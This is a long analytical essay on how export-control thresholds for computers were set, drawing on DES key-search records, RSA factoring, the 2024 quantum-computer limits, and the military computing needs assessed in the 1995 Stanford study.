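For most of that time, an old IBM computer with a 486 processor coordinated the work over a connection of 28.8 kilobits per second, about the speed of a home modem. It easily managed some 10,000 machines, because it only had to assign each one a block of keys to try and receive a report about half an hour later. The job would not have benefited from a supercomputer's fast internal connections.

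A second internet search, early in 1998, took 39 days. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, noted that the improvement was greater than it looked, because the first group had found its key after trying 25% of the possibilities, while the second had to try 85% (Diffie 1998). The second group must therefore have averaged about 18 billion keys a second.

Then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to find DES keys. It was campaigning against official claims that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. The machine was an ordinary personal computer attached to a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, it had more than 1,800 chips, each with 24 units that scanned separate ranges of keys, and a total budget under $250,000,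 most of which went on research and design. In July 1998 the machine found the key to RSA's next challenge in 56 hours.

The builders designed the machine for 90 billion keys a second. The EFF reported more than 88 billion over the whole search, and Rambus more than 92 billion at the moment of success. At the design rate, the average search takes

2^55 ÷ (9 × 10^10) ≈ 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days.

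So the EFF was lucky to find the key in 56 hours, since the machine can try only about a quarter of the keys in that time. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's, 1998) gave almost the same average, 4.5 days, and put the cost at $220,000. The EFF had a political point to make, but it won a public contest with the machine, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

Diffie thought the EFF's purpose-built machine mattered more than the internet searches, because nobody can hide a collaboration of thousands of volunteers, which makes it useless against real secrets. But a government could run the search on its own office computers, and ten thousand Pentiums would take about six weeks on average to find a key. It could also build a machine like the EFF's, which would require someone to make the chips but no computer anywhere near the thresholds of 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops that then applied to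 Tier 3 countries.

A deadline increases the amount of hardware a codebreaker needs, but the codebreaker can still buy it in small pieces rather than as one fast machine. In January 1999, the EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found the key in another contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes, testing 245 billion keys a second by the end, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. This too was quicker than average, since testing half the keys at that rate takes about 41 hours. An agency that had to recover a DES key within a day could have met the deadline, on average, by building five of the EFF's machines for at most $1.25 million.

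### The defender's choice of key length

Every bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work. The table applies the EFF machine's design rate to other key lengths, on the assumption that testing a longer key takes no more time.

| Key length | Average search on one EFF machine | Machines needed for an average of one day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 6 seconds | 1 |
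| 56 bits | 4.6 days | 5 |
| 64 bits | 3.2 years | 1,200 |
| 75 bits | 6,700 years | 2.4 million |
| 90 bits | 220 million years | 80 billion |
| 128 bits | 6 × 10^19 years | 2 × 10^22 |

Whoever chooses the cipher decides how much computing a brute-force attack requires. A codebreaker's target can make such an attack infeasible by switching to a longer key. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. The message that the EFF's machine decrypted read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". A bomb designer's computing needs, by contrast, depend on physics and the available test data, and a foreign government cannot raise them.

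Blaze and colleagues advised using keys of at least 75 bits in 1996. They estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million of custom chips would take 70 days to find a 75-bit key, at a cost of $19 million per key. For new systems they recommended at least 90 bits, reasoning that the computing available for a given price doubles every 18 months, which over 20 years would let an attacker break keys about 14 bits longer.

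The EFF's machine is a fair check on the estimates by Blaze and colleagues, who had calculated that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. Two and a half years later, the EFF spent somewhat less and needed 4.6 days, about 37 times as long. One likely reason is that Blaze and colleagues priced the chips at $10 each, which an attacker might pay when buying in quantity, whereas the EFF spent most of its money designing a single machine. A 37-fold error is equivalent to only about five bits of key, so it would hardly have mattered to anyone who followed the advice to use 75 bits. It would matter much more for an export threshold, because a factor of 37 is roughly the whole increase from the 195 Mtops of 1991 to the 7,000 of 1996.

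Two American export policies conflicted. The government limited foreign access to fast computers, partly to protect secrets, but it also restricted exports of strong encryption. In 1996 mass-market software for export could generally use only 40-bit keys. Two French graduate students had just recovered such a key within days, using idle time on the computers of the École Polytechnique in Paris. The government presumably restricted encryption partly so that it could keep reading other countries' messages, but the restrictions kept weak ciphers in wide use, and no plausible export threshold for computers could protect those ciphers.

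The times in the table also assume that the attacker has no better method than trying keys, so the minimum computing needed may be lower. A flaw in the cipher, or carelessness in using it, can allow a shortcut. Blaze and colleagues assumed that no shortcut existed, but warned that cryptographers consider this assumption rash and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as brute force alone requires. Nobody can be certain from examining a cipher that it has no weakness. The minimum that an official uses to set a threshold can therefore drop suddenly without any change in the available computers, and the people who know about the drop may keep it secret.

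### Public-key ciphers

Public-key ciphers, an important family, have well-known shortcuts for breaking them. DES is symmetric, so the sender and receiver share one secret key. A public-key cipher uses two keys, a public one that anybody can use to encrypt and a private one that decrypts. This lets strangers communicate securely, and in practice people mostly use it to exchange the keys for a symmetric cipher. In RSA, the best-known example, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the two primes can work out the private key.

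The number field sieve, the best known method for factoring on ordinary computers, is far quicker than trying every possibility. The work it takes to factor a number N grows roughly as exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)). By this formula, a 2,048-bit number is about a billion times harder to factor than a 1,024-bit one. Adding thirty bits to a symmetric cipher's key would have the same effect. This is why Blaze and colleagues wrote that public-key ciphers need keys at least ten times as long as those of symmetric ciphers for the same level of security.

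The computing needed to break a code also depends on the state of mathematics. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and one of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 volunteers with about 1,600 computers factored it in eight months. Faster machines account for part of the difference, but the volunteers also used a much better method that nobody knew in 1977. An export threshold based on Rivest's estimate would have been too high to cover any existing computer.

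The Stanford study's argument also has a gap when applied to factoring. Most of the work can be split among separate machines as easily as a key search, but the last stage cannot. It involves solving one enormous system of equations, which takes a lot of memory and constant communication. When a team led by the Dutch mathematician Herman te Riele factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, they used about 300 workstations and personal computers for the first stage and a Cray C916 in Amsterdam for the last. *Building on the Basics* rates that model at 21,125 Mtops, about three times the 7,000 Mtops above which every sale to a Tier 3 country needed a licence.

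So a controlled supercomputer was useful for at least one codebreaking job in the 1990s. The exception is narrow, because a smaller machine with enough memory could have finished the last stage more slowly, other teams later learned to run that stage on clusters, and anyone worried about the attack could use a longer RSA key. The Stanford researchers' conclusion holds up fairly well, but they reached it by treating all codebreaking as key search.

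### The 34-qubit threshold

In 2024 several governments set a new export threshold for quantum computers, which could make RSA easy to break. These computers store information in qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could factor numbers exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Quantum computers have a much smaller advantage against symmetric ciphers. At best they reduce the number of steps to its square root, so doubling the key length restores the original security.

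Britain's rule became public in March and requires a licence for machines with more than 34 qubits (Baker, 2024, *UK Cracks Down on Quantum Computer Exports*). Canada's controls took effect on 20 July and apply to "34 or more physical qubits" with a small margin of error (WorldECR, 2024, *Canada*). The United States followed on 6 September. It had proposed an export-control entry for quantum computers in 2021 but then stalled over coordination between agencies and the risk of hurting its own industry, Lawfare reported.

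Under the American entry, a machine with more qubits can make more errors and still need a licence. From 34 qubits, the entry covers only machines that make at most one error per 10,000 runs of a standard two-qubit operation. The limit rises to one in 1,000 from 100 qubits, and there is no error condition from 2,000 qubits. The error limits improve on Mtops in one respect, because they take some account of whether the machine works well enough to be useful.

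Officials said very little about how they arrived at these numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the American rule, gives national security as the basis and explains at length that the controls match those of international partners. Its opening explanation does not mention a codebreaking task or the size of machine needed for one. Canadian officials came closer to naming a purpose. In Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024), published that December, they warned that quantum computers "with sufficient capability" may be able to break information security tools and expose national secrets, but they did not say how much capability is sufficient.

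In *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), the German research network DFN found no valid official justification for the limits. It noted that the wording was identical from country to country, which suggested secret negotiations beforehand. It also objected that the rules covered machines too weak for any practical use.

In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that a quantum computer with just under a million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week. He assumed one error in 1,000 operations. The American export rule covers machines with that error rate starting at 100 qubits, about a ten-thousandth of what Gidney's method needs. The rule's lowest threshold is 34 qubits. Most of the million qubits would be used to correct errors. As Scientific American explained, researchers had generally expected to need more than 1,000 physical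 qubits to make one dependable "logical" qubit.

The estimate has been falling quickly. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå put it at 20 million qubits running for eight hours, under the same hardware assumptions. The twentyfold reduction since then came from better algorithms and better error correction, and further reductions would not be surprising. But another tenfold reduction would still leave the estimate at about 3,000 times the lowest control level of 34 qubits, so governments did not base that level on the minimum needed to break RSA.

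One possible explanation for the 34-qubit threshold is that 34 qubits is near the limit of what an ordinary server can simulate. A complete description of the state of 34 qubits takes 2^34 complex numbers, or about 275 gigabytes at the usual precision, and each extra qubit doubles that. A large conventional machine can do any calculation that a quantum computer below this size can do. No government has confirmed this guess. If it is right, the threshold is based on when conventional machines can no longer replace quantum computers, rather than on the needs of any military task.

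DFN suspected that governments feared buyers could learn from today's machines how to build better ones. Preventing this is a more sensible aim than stopping a 34-qubit computer from breaking codes, but it requires different evidence, about how much a foreign laboratory gains from owning an imported machine. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged that the controls slow Chinese progress only temporarily and speed up the growth of a Chinese supply chain.

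Quantum computers suit an export threshold better in one way than the machines of the 1990s did. A hundred quantum computers with 10,000 qubits each cannot do the work of one with a million unless they are connected by links that preserve quantum states, which are difficult to build. Without such links, a buyer could not get around the threshold by dividing the work among many small machines, as was possible with key search. If governments could estimate with any confidence what breaking RSA requires, a limit on the size of a single machine might hold.

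Defenders can also change their ciphers, however. In August 2024, about three weeks before the American rule appeared, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for public-key encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Messages sent with the new ciphers should be safe from Shor's method, whatever anyone exports. But a foreign agency can store messages sent with RSA now and decrypt them once it has a large enough quantum computer, so the controls may still delay the exposure of secrets that have to last for decades.

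## How much computing aircraft design, forecasting and battlefield sensors need

By 1995 neither nuclear weapons nor codebreaking, the traditional reasons for controlling computers, gave a usable threshold. A first bomb needed too little computing, and codebreakers could spread a key search over ordinary machines. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman and colleagues therefore turned to conventional arms. They called the design of weapons such as stealth aircraft the "bread and butter" of American military computing. They considered direct support for operations, such as forecasting the weather or processing radar signals, the fastest-growing use.

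The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications in about three months, but had time for interviews about only a small fraction of them. They also wrote that it was unclear whether these uses were as compelling a reason for controls as nuclear weapons, codebreaking and submarine hunting had been during the Cold War.

### Stealth aircraft

The designer of a stealth aircraft has to calculate how air flows over the surface and how the surface scatters radar waves, then find a shape that does well on both. The airflow is calculated on a mesh, as in warhead simulations. One popular method for the radar problem reduces it to a large system of linear equations, as Richard Games of the MITRE Corporation explains in *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements* (2001). The computing required grows with the cube of the number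 of unknowns, so doubling the unknowns multiplies it by eight.

Goodman and colleagues asked designers which computer they had used and what the least powerful adequate one would have been.

| Aircraft | Computer used (Mtops) | Least that would have done (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth attack aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A rival design to the B-2 stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
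| A candidate for the Joint Advanced Strike Technology programme | 4,864 | 3,485 |

Senior computational scientists at Lockheed, which built the F-117A, thought that a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, would just have met their needs. The machine they said they used had more than 200 times the VAX's rating.

That machine is listed as an IBM 3090/250, which must be wrong because IBM didn't announce the 3090 series until 1985. Goodman and colleagues date the design work to 1978–1980, and the aircraft first flew on 18 June 1981, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. The bomber entry has the same problem, because the Air Force chose Northrop's B-2 over its rival in 1981. Perhaps an engineer interviewed in 1995 remembered the mainframe his company had used later in the 1980s, and the researchers then looked up its rating.

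If anything, the mistake strengthens their conclusion about stealth. Lockheed's designers must have used an earlier computer, almost certainly a slower one, so the 189 Mtops given as the minimum for the bomber is probably too high. But the mistake also casts doubt on the rest of the data. The dates of a famous aircraft and a commercial computer are easy to check, but hardly anyone outside the Navy can check the minimum for a classified sonar program. The researchers had no time to go back to the people they interviewed, and they warned that some errors would remain. An error of 50% could matter a good deal for an application at 7,000 Mtops, though not for an aircraft that needed 0.8 or even 189 Mtops, since both figures are far below any threshold under discussion in 1995.

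Goodman and colleagues attributed the F-117A's flat panels to the frequencies of the radars that the aircraft had to avoid. They called the popular explanation, that the computers of the day could not handle curves, a myth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* describes how the panels scatter a radar beam away from its source, which the B-2 achieves with compound curves. Even if the popular explanation were true, it would be poor support for export controls, because designers short of computing power would still have built a successful stealth aircraft by choosing a shape they could calculate.

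The F-22 was harder to design because it had to manoeuvre as a fighter and evade a wider range of radars. Goodman and colleagues contradict themselves about how much computing this took. They wrote that the designers could probably have used the IBM mainframe again and that the Cray Y-MP was simply more economical. A paragraph later, they wrote that nobody could design such an aircraft without high-performance computing, because less powerful machines could not process the detailed three-dimensional simulations. They may have had different parts of the work in mind, since they noted that engineers had moved some of the radar calculations to workstations but still needed large machines for others. Either way, the Cray was rated at 958 Mtops, and from 1996 military buyers in China or Russia could import computers with more than twice that rating without a licence.

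The Pentagon office that bought supercomputers for military researchers took a different view. In *High Performance Computing Contributions to DoD Mission Success 1998* (1998), its director wrote that such computing was "on the critical path" for the F-22, the Seawolf submarine and similar programmes. This is plausible, but a task is on the critical path if delaying it delays the whole project, and a slower machine might still be able to do it. The statement also introduces a collection of 100 success stories from an office whose budget depended on such successes.

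### Materials and manufacturing

Goodman and colleagues judged that advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle than computing for a country that wanted stealth aircraft or stealthy cruise missiles. A calculated shape hides an aircraft only if a factory can reproduce it accurately, including the joints and door edges, in materials that do not spoil the effect, and a faster computer helps little with this. The researchers made the same point about quiet submarines, which also require special materials and computer-controlled machine tools.

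People on both sides of the export debate accepted some version of this argument. The Commerce Department, which wanted looser controls, told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the Stanford study, so its opinion adds little independent support. The Cox Committee, which was much more worried about exports, also wrote that China needed software, test data from weapon systems and quality-controlled production to get the full benefit of its American computers.

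Computers may still be useful to a country that lacks the other ingredients, because it may acquire them later. By 1995, though, the computing needed to design stealth aircraft was well below the level that any government could control. The strike-aircraft candidate, the most demanding design in the table, needed 3,485 Mtops, and Goodman and colleagues put the lower limit of control at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops.

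### The two-thirds finding

Aircraft design was fairly typical of military research and development. Goodman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the programmes they examined could manage with computers too common to control. In one passage, they write that more than two-thirds of the applications can run on computers below the limit of control. In another, they write that about two-thirds can run "at some level of adequacy" on clusters or networks of such computers, which is a weaker claim because it allows for linked machines and worse results.

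The finding probably holds in its weaker form. For most programmes, the researchers had only records of the computers in use or on managers' wish lists, which tend to overstate the minimum needed. But the count treats every programme as equally important. Goodman and colleagues noted that the jobs on the fastest machines tended to be important enough to justify the expense, so the remaining third may have included much of what an export control official would most want to protect.

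The Cox Committee reported in 1999 that nearly 44% of American defence applications ran on computers below 7,000 Mtops, which implies that most ran on faster ones. This figure and the earlier one can both be right, despite the apparent difference, because the Committee counted machines in use several years later, after the Pentagon had bought many new ones.

Armour design shows why much of this work has no firm minimum computing requirement. American designers used a Cray-2, rated at 1,098 Mtops, to simulate how a projectile penetrates a plate. A single run for advanced armour took about 200 hours, and a full analysis of one candidate took up to 14,000 hours, or 19 months. If the ratings are a fair guide, a foreign designer could finish the same analysis in about 20 weeks on a 4,500-Mtops computer, whose export cannot be controlled.

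War can impose a deadline on such work. During the Gulf War, American engineers designed the GBU-28, a bomb for destroying deep bunkers, and the Air Force used it in battle within weeks. The Department of Defense's *Contributions to DoD Mission Success from High Performance Computing* (1996) credits the speed of the design to simulations on fast computers. A 20-week calculation would have finished too late. But few weapons programmes face such a deadline, and an export threshold that slows them all equally mostly just delays the buyer.

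Some research needed more computing power than anyone could freely buy. Modelling the sea bottom for sonar in shallow water took at least 8,000 to 9,600 Mtops, and other acoustic models needed more than 20,000 Mtops and a large, fast memory. In 1995 nobody could readily convert these programs to run on a cluster, because each part of the calculation depended on the rest.

Games returned to the question in April 2001, when he spent two weeks interviewing American military and intelligence users about ten kinds of work. He asked whether they could manage with large computers built from ordinary commercial microprocessors instead of a traditional Cray's specially designed processors. In nine areas, including stealth, armour and weather forecasting, they broadly could. Stealth calculations ran especially well, at 70% to 80% of the hardware's theoretical speed. The exception was codebreaking,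 which Goodman and colleagues had considered the easiest case for ordinary machines. Some codebreaking research needs rapid access to scattered items in one enormous memory, and commercial machines were bad at this. The Stanford researchers were therefore largely right about conventional weapons but too sweeping about codebreaking.

### Weather forecasts

A weather forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather arrives. Forecasts also matter in war because weather can change military plans. The atomic bomb was dropped on Nagasaki because cloud hid the original target, and weather affected the timing of both the Normandy landings and the 1991 attack on Iraqi forces.

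According to Goodman and colleagues, a workstation of about 200 Mtops could run a typical global model with grid points 120 kilometres apart. A tactical forecast with points 45 kilometres apart required more than 10,000 Mtops. Most of this difference could come from the finer grid. Reducing the spacing from 120 to 45 kilometres means 2.67 times as many points along each horizontal direction and, as in a warhead simulation, 2.67 times as many time steps. So the work for the same area grows by

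(120 ÷ 45)^3 ≈ 19, and 19 × 200 ≈ 3,800 Mtops.

That leaves a factor of nearly three unexplained. If the modellers also divided the atmosphere into 2.67 times as many layers, the total would be about 10,100 Mtops, almost exactly the stated requirement. The match is probably a coincidence, because forecasters do not have to add layers at the same rate as grid points, and a tactical model covers only a region. For a tenth of the Earth's surface, the finer grid would need only about 380 Mtops, less than twice the global model's requirement.

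Other factors must therefore account for much of the 10,000. A regional model needs a wider forecast to supply conditions at its edges. It may include more detailed physics, such as the interaction of air and sea near a coast. The military centres also had to forecast for several regions and services each day, and commanders needed some results sooner than others. One can compare the 200 and the 10,000 only roughly without knowing the area, the number of layers and the time allowed for each run.

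The larger figure is also close to the rating of the computers the forecasters already had. Numerical forecasts for all the armed services ran on eight-processor Cray C90s, rated at 10,625 Mtops, which users considered "barely adequate". On weather programs these machines sustained about 3,000 Mflops, or 28% of their rating. A computer with a lower rating that suited the programs better could have done the same work.

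The deadline is still a constraint. If the C90 takes three hours to produce a 36-hour forecast, a computer of 1,000 Mtops would take about 32 hours, leaving only four hours of useful warning. Forecasters can also save time by covering a smaller area. The American requirement depends on strategy as well as on the physics of the atmosphere, because American forces wanted detailed forecasts for anywhere in the world at short notice. A country that expects to fight near its own borders could run the same 45-kilometre grid over a fifth of the area and need roughly a fifth of the computing, about 2,000 Mtops.

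Linked workstations were a poor substitute at the time. In one experiment that Goodman and colleagues describe, 16 IBM workstations rated at about 640 Mtops combined took four times as long to run a weather model as a single Cray processor rated at 500 Mtops. Using more than eight workstations helped little. The experimenters predicted that the cluster would reach only half the Cray's speed even with a network 100 times faster.

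This limitation did not last long. HPCwire (1999) carried an announcement that the Forecast Systems Laboratory, an American government research centre, had chosen a large cluster for its weather models. The vendor promised that it would prove clusters ready for routine work, but this was only a sales claim. By 2001, however, the Navy's forecasting centre was replacing its Crays with Silicon Graphics machines, according to Route Fifty's *Federal weather forecasting faces bleeding edge* (2001). Games found that computers with commercial processors could meet the military's forecasting deadlines, though inefficiently. One global model ran at 40% to 45% of theoretical speed on six Cray processors, but at only 10% to 15% on 60 Silicon Graphics processors. Converting the software had taken about three years, so the old Crays gave their owners a temporary advantage.

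### Radar, airborne imaging and sonar

Processing sensor data has a stricter deadline than computing a forecast because the data arrive continuously. A computer that processes data at half the rate they arrive falls another 30 minutes behind every hour.

The most demanding example in the Stanford study was a new kind of towed sonar, in which a ship or submarine pulls several lines of underwater microphones. The lines would produce about 2 billion bits per second. Goodman and colleagues estimated that processing them would take a sustained speed of 60,000 Mflops, or 30 operations per bit. Computers rarely sustain more than half their theoretical speed, so the researchers put the requirement at 120,000 Mtops or more. A massively parallel computer would run this work at only 10% efficiency, so it would need a rating of about 600,000 Mtops.

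In 1995 the most powerful computers in the world were rated at just over 100,000 Mtops, and all of them were too large to fit on a submarine. A slower machine could not do the job, but this requirement could not help set an export threshold that year because no American company had a suitable computer to export.

Airborne imaging has similar requirements. A synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it collects along its flight path into a detailed picture, using 500 to 1,500 operations per pixel. One planned drone was to process strips of 1,500 by 150,000 pixels, each requiring 110 to 340 billion operations. Goodman and colleagues estimated that the drone needed a sustained speed of 50,000 Mflops, or about 80,000 Mtops, enough to finish a strip every two to seven seconds.

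The limits on size and power aboard a drone rule out linked workstations. Processing images on board is partly a way to save radio capacity, since it reduces the amount of data to transmit by a factor of eight to ten. With a good enough radio link, a country could instead send the raw data to the ground and process it there, where size and electricity matter much less.

The computing that a radar aircraft needs depends on what its crew hopes to detect. The AWACS aircraft, which watches for other aircraft over a wide area, had long used a signal processor that performed 600 million operations per second. Its replacement sustained about 12,000 million, and engineers were developing a computer of 40,000 to 80,000 Mtops for AWACS and other aircraft. The extra speed lets the radar detect fainter targets with fewer false alarms. Detecting ordinary aircraft takes far less computing than detecting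 a stealth aircraft such as the F-117A. The United States could raise the amount of computing that an adversary's radar needed by making its own aircraft stealthier, somewhat as a longer key raises the amount needed to break a cipher.

A ground-based radar for missile defence shows a different weakness of the thresholds. It used four computers of 5,152 Mtops each. Goodman and colleagues thought that a larger number of smaller machines could not replace them, because the links between the smaller machines could not carry data fast enough. Each of the four computers was below the 1996 licence level for civilian buyers in Tier 3, so a front company posing as a civilian user could have bought all four, one at a time, without a licence.

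Goodman and colleagues concluded that virtually all the operational uses they examined needed at least 7,000 Mtops, and most more than 10,000. Their own examples do not support "virtually all". They put the computers then used for battle management at 100 to 1,000 Mtops. The submarine-detecting sensor that took thousands of Mtops to develop would need only about 500 once in service. In the Gulf War, the military communications network ran mostly on Sun workstations of 21 to 53 Mtops. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but worked well by February 1991, entirely because of better software. The conclusion fits a narrower group of new and ambitious systems, which supplied much of the evidence for the upper bound of the study's proposed threshold.

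### Civilian users of the same machines

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a military use that a threshold cannot separate from a civilian one. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that both rely on the same basic techniques. The American civilian weather service also used the same model of computer as the military, a Cray C90, until a fire damaged it in September 1999. Its IBM replacement had a peak speed of 690,000 Mflops, according to Route Fifty's *Weather computer zooms in* (2000).

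Foreign weather services also had fast computers, and several had bought them from Japan. A table in the National Research Council's *Capacity of U.S. Climate Modeling to Support Climate Change Assessment Activities* (1998) lists a Danish centre whose NEC computer could sustain 12,000 Mflops, four times what the American military's C90s had reached on weather programs three years earlier. Australia's computer could sustain at least 20,000 Mflops. Neither country was a target of the controls, but their purchases show that computers this fast were normal equipment for a national weather service.

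A defender of the threshold can reply that it only has to pick out sales for officials to examine, not separate the uses by itself. Officials can then ask who the buyer is and attach conditions. This works reasonably well where a military job looks different from a civilian one, as a weapons simulation would on a computer licensed for forecasting the monsoon. It works badly for the forecasts themselves, because a civilian weather service can run its model as the licence allows and pass the results to the air force. The air force then gets most of the benefit without using the computer, and an inspector will find nothing wrong.

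Military signal processing is easier to separate from civilian uses, at least for field equipment. Oil companies also process large amounts of sensor data from seismic surveys, but they can usually do it in an office. A computer built to survive vibration in an aircraft and run on a few kilowatts has a narrower range of buyers. An export rule based on size, power consumption and ruggedness would therefore identify military equipment better than one based on Mtops, which measures none of them.

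Even this distinction was becoming less reliable. In 1996 the Defense Department expected commercial computers to replace the expensive custom-built "black boxes" in its sensor systems. Games reported that by 2001 one contractor had moved the program that forms radar images for the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft from a Cray to ordinary Silicon Graphics computers. The largest jobs still needed special accelerators, but the contractors hoped to do without those too.

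## How the 1995 study turned estimates into a threshold

The minimum requirements that American users reported in 1995 ranged from 0.8 Mtops for a stealth aircraft to more than 100,000 Mtops for a new sonar. The list alone couldn't determine a threshold, because anyone could already buy the computers at the bottom, and a threshold near the top would allow exports of the computers needed for nearly every other use. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart therefore proposed a method for deriving a threshold from the list in *Building on the Basics*.

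Early in 1995 an interagency group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a review of the supercomputer arrangement with Japan to prepare for talks later that year. The researchers had little time to devise their method, since they worked only from late April to late July. They hoped officials would repeat the exercise every year, and cared about the method at least as much as the 1995 figures.

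### The three premises

The method begins with three premises on which, in the researchers' view, the whole policy had always depended:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems except in a badly degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on the same problems.
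3. Something about the computers allows governments to control them effectively.

If the first premise is false, withholding a computer denies the buyer nothing important. If the second is false, the buyer cannot exploit the results. If the third is false, the policy may have a good purpose but no means of achieving it. Goodman and colleagues thought all three had held during the Cold War. They knew of few cases from that period in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western high-performance computer.

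The first premise also implicitly assumes that speed is the most important property of a computer for these problems, and that a single figure, such as the Mtops rating, can measure it. Both assumptions are doubtful for any use limited by memory, electrical power or the links between processors. The researchers acknowledged this at length, but they had little choice because the export rules were written in Mtops.

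The 1995 study tested the first and third premises with numbers. It largely took the second for granted, offering a general table of what selected countries could do and leaving the rest to foreign policy officials and the intelligence agencies. GAO later criticised the study for this, because the government had asked for an assessment of those countries.

### The lower bound

Governments can't stop the spread of computers below some level of performance. The lower bound for an export threshold is the speed of the most powerful computer whose export nobody can control, or of the best computer the countries of concern already have or can build, whichever is higher.

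In earlier years, computers built in Russia, China and India had sometimes been faster than the American products. India's Param 8600 of 1992 had a peak speed of 1,500 Mflops, and a Chinese computer that passed its state tests the same year reached 400 Mflops. But in the early 1990s nearly all the American workstation makers began putting several processors into one machine with a shared memory, and within three years the performance of these machines rose about a hundredfold. By 1995 they had overtaken most, if not all, of what the three countries could build, so American products set the lower bound.

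Goodman and colleagues used six features to judge whether a computer was controllable. A computer is harder to control if it is small, has sold in large numbers, is sold through dealers, has a low starting price, is an old enough model to have a second-hand market, or is easy for its owner to make more powerful. They gave no formula for combining these features. Manufacturers disagreed even on how many machines a company can keep track of, giving answers from about 200 to several thousand.

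The 1995 study judged machines like the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series to be the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995. In March 1994, a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge with 18 processors cost $1.2 million, while a version with two cost $128,000. A buyer could import the small version, which fell below the threshold, and add processors later without telling anyone. Both manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could not know how many processors each one contained.

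These computers were therefore uncontrollable in a rather narrow sense. The government could have rated every machine at its largest possible configuration, which would have closed this route but required many more licence applications. According to GAO, the researchers noted in a 1998 paper that this would remove the concern about secret upgrades. The lower bound therefore depends partly on how much trouble a government is willing to take, and Goodman and colleagues conceded that officials, vendors and users would probably disagree about how much burden was tolerable.

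The researchers assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its first sale, when many are in use and owners have begun to resell them. This made short-term forecasts fairly easy, because the machines that would set the bound in 1997 were already coming onto the market. They estimated the bound at about 4,200 Mtops for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. In their summary, they gave it as 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995, rising to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They also expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, but this forecast was less certain because it depended on computers not yet on sale.

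The two-year delay may be too long. Manufacturers often made 70% to 90% of a workstation's lifetime sales in its first two years, and the researchers accepted that some models might escape control after only one. Moving every estimate forward by a year would put the bound for 1996 at about 7,600 instead of 4,800. (Even on this assumption they thought a threshold of 7,000 would last until early 1997, which is hard to square with their own figures.)

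The 1995 study left clusters of linked workstations out of the calculation, although nobody could control those either. Clusters did so poorly on work such as mesh calculations that a bound set by their total rating would have lifted export controls on single machines that were far more useful to a weapons designer. Leaving them out seems right, but it makes the bound too low for work that divides easily, such as searching for a cipher key.

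### The upper bound

The upper bound comes from the military uses. The researchers tried to find the minimum computing power each use required. They set aside every use that needed less than the lower bound, since no export rule could prevent it, and looked for the least demanding important uses among the rest. A threshold above the requirements of those uses would allow the export of computers powerful enough for them.

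In symbols, let U be the rating of the most powerful uncontrollable computer and F that of the best computer the countries of concern have from other sources. Then

lower bound L = the larger of U and F,

upper bound H = the smallest minimum requirement, among the important uses, that is greater than L.

Any threshold between L and H satisfies the premises. A cautious official will choose one near L, to control whatever can be controlled, while an official who wants to help exporters will choose one just below H, which gives up no important use that is still worth protecting.

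Goodman and colleagues found a group of research and development uses starting at roughly 7,000 Mtops and a group of military operations at about 10,000. The first group included work on underwater acoustic sensors and the shipboard detector of anti-ship missiles, for which 7,400 might be just enough. It also included a Navy system for drawing maps from radar images almost as fast as they arrived, which needed at least 8,000 and perhaps 24,000. The second group included military weather forecasting, processing images aboard drones, and simulating how a nuclear blast strikes a shelter or vehicle, which is much simpler than simulating the explosion of the weapon itself.

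In mid-1995, then, the defensible range ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 Mtops.

### What happens when the bounds cross

If the lower bound rises above the computing needs of every use that justifies the controls, no threshold can be justified. A threshold below the bound is unenforceable, and one above it leaves computers powerful enough for all of those uses uncontrolled. Goodman and colleagues wrote that if no range of valid thresholds could be found, the premises did not hold and the government would have to question the policy itself.

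Their own forecasts put that point in the near future for the uses they had found. The lower bound would reach about 7,500 Mtops in late 1996 or 1997, passing the start of the first group. If it then rose steadily to 16,000 by the end of 1999, it would reach 10,000 in about 1998 and soon pass most of the second group. Acoustic modelling and a few other research programs needing 20,000 Mtops or more would still be worth protecting.

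They did not think the policy would necessarily end there, because new uses appear as computers improve. They recalled the early prediction that the world would never need a dozen computers like ENIAC, the American machine of the 1940s. If new uses keep appearing, H will rise each time L overtakes it, and there will always be a threshold to defend.

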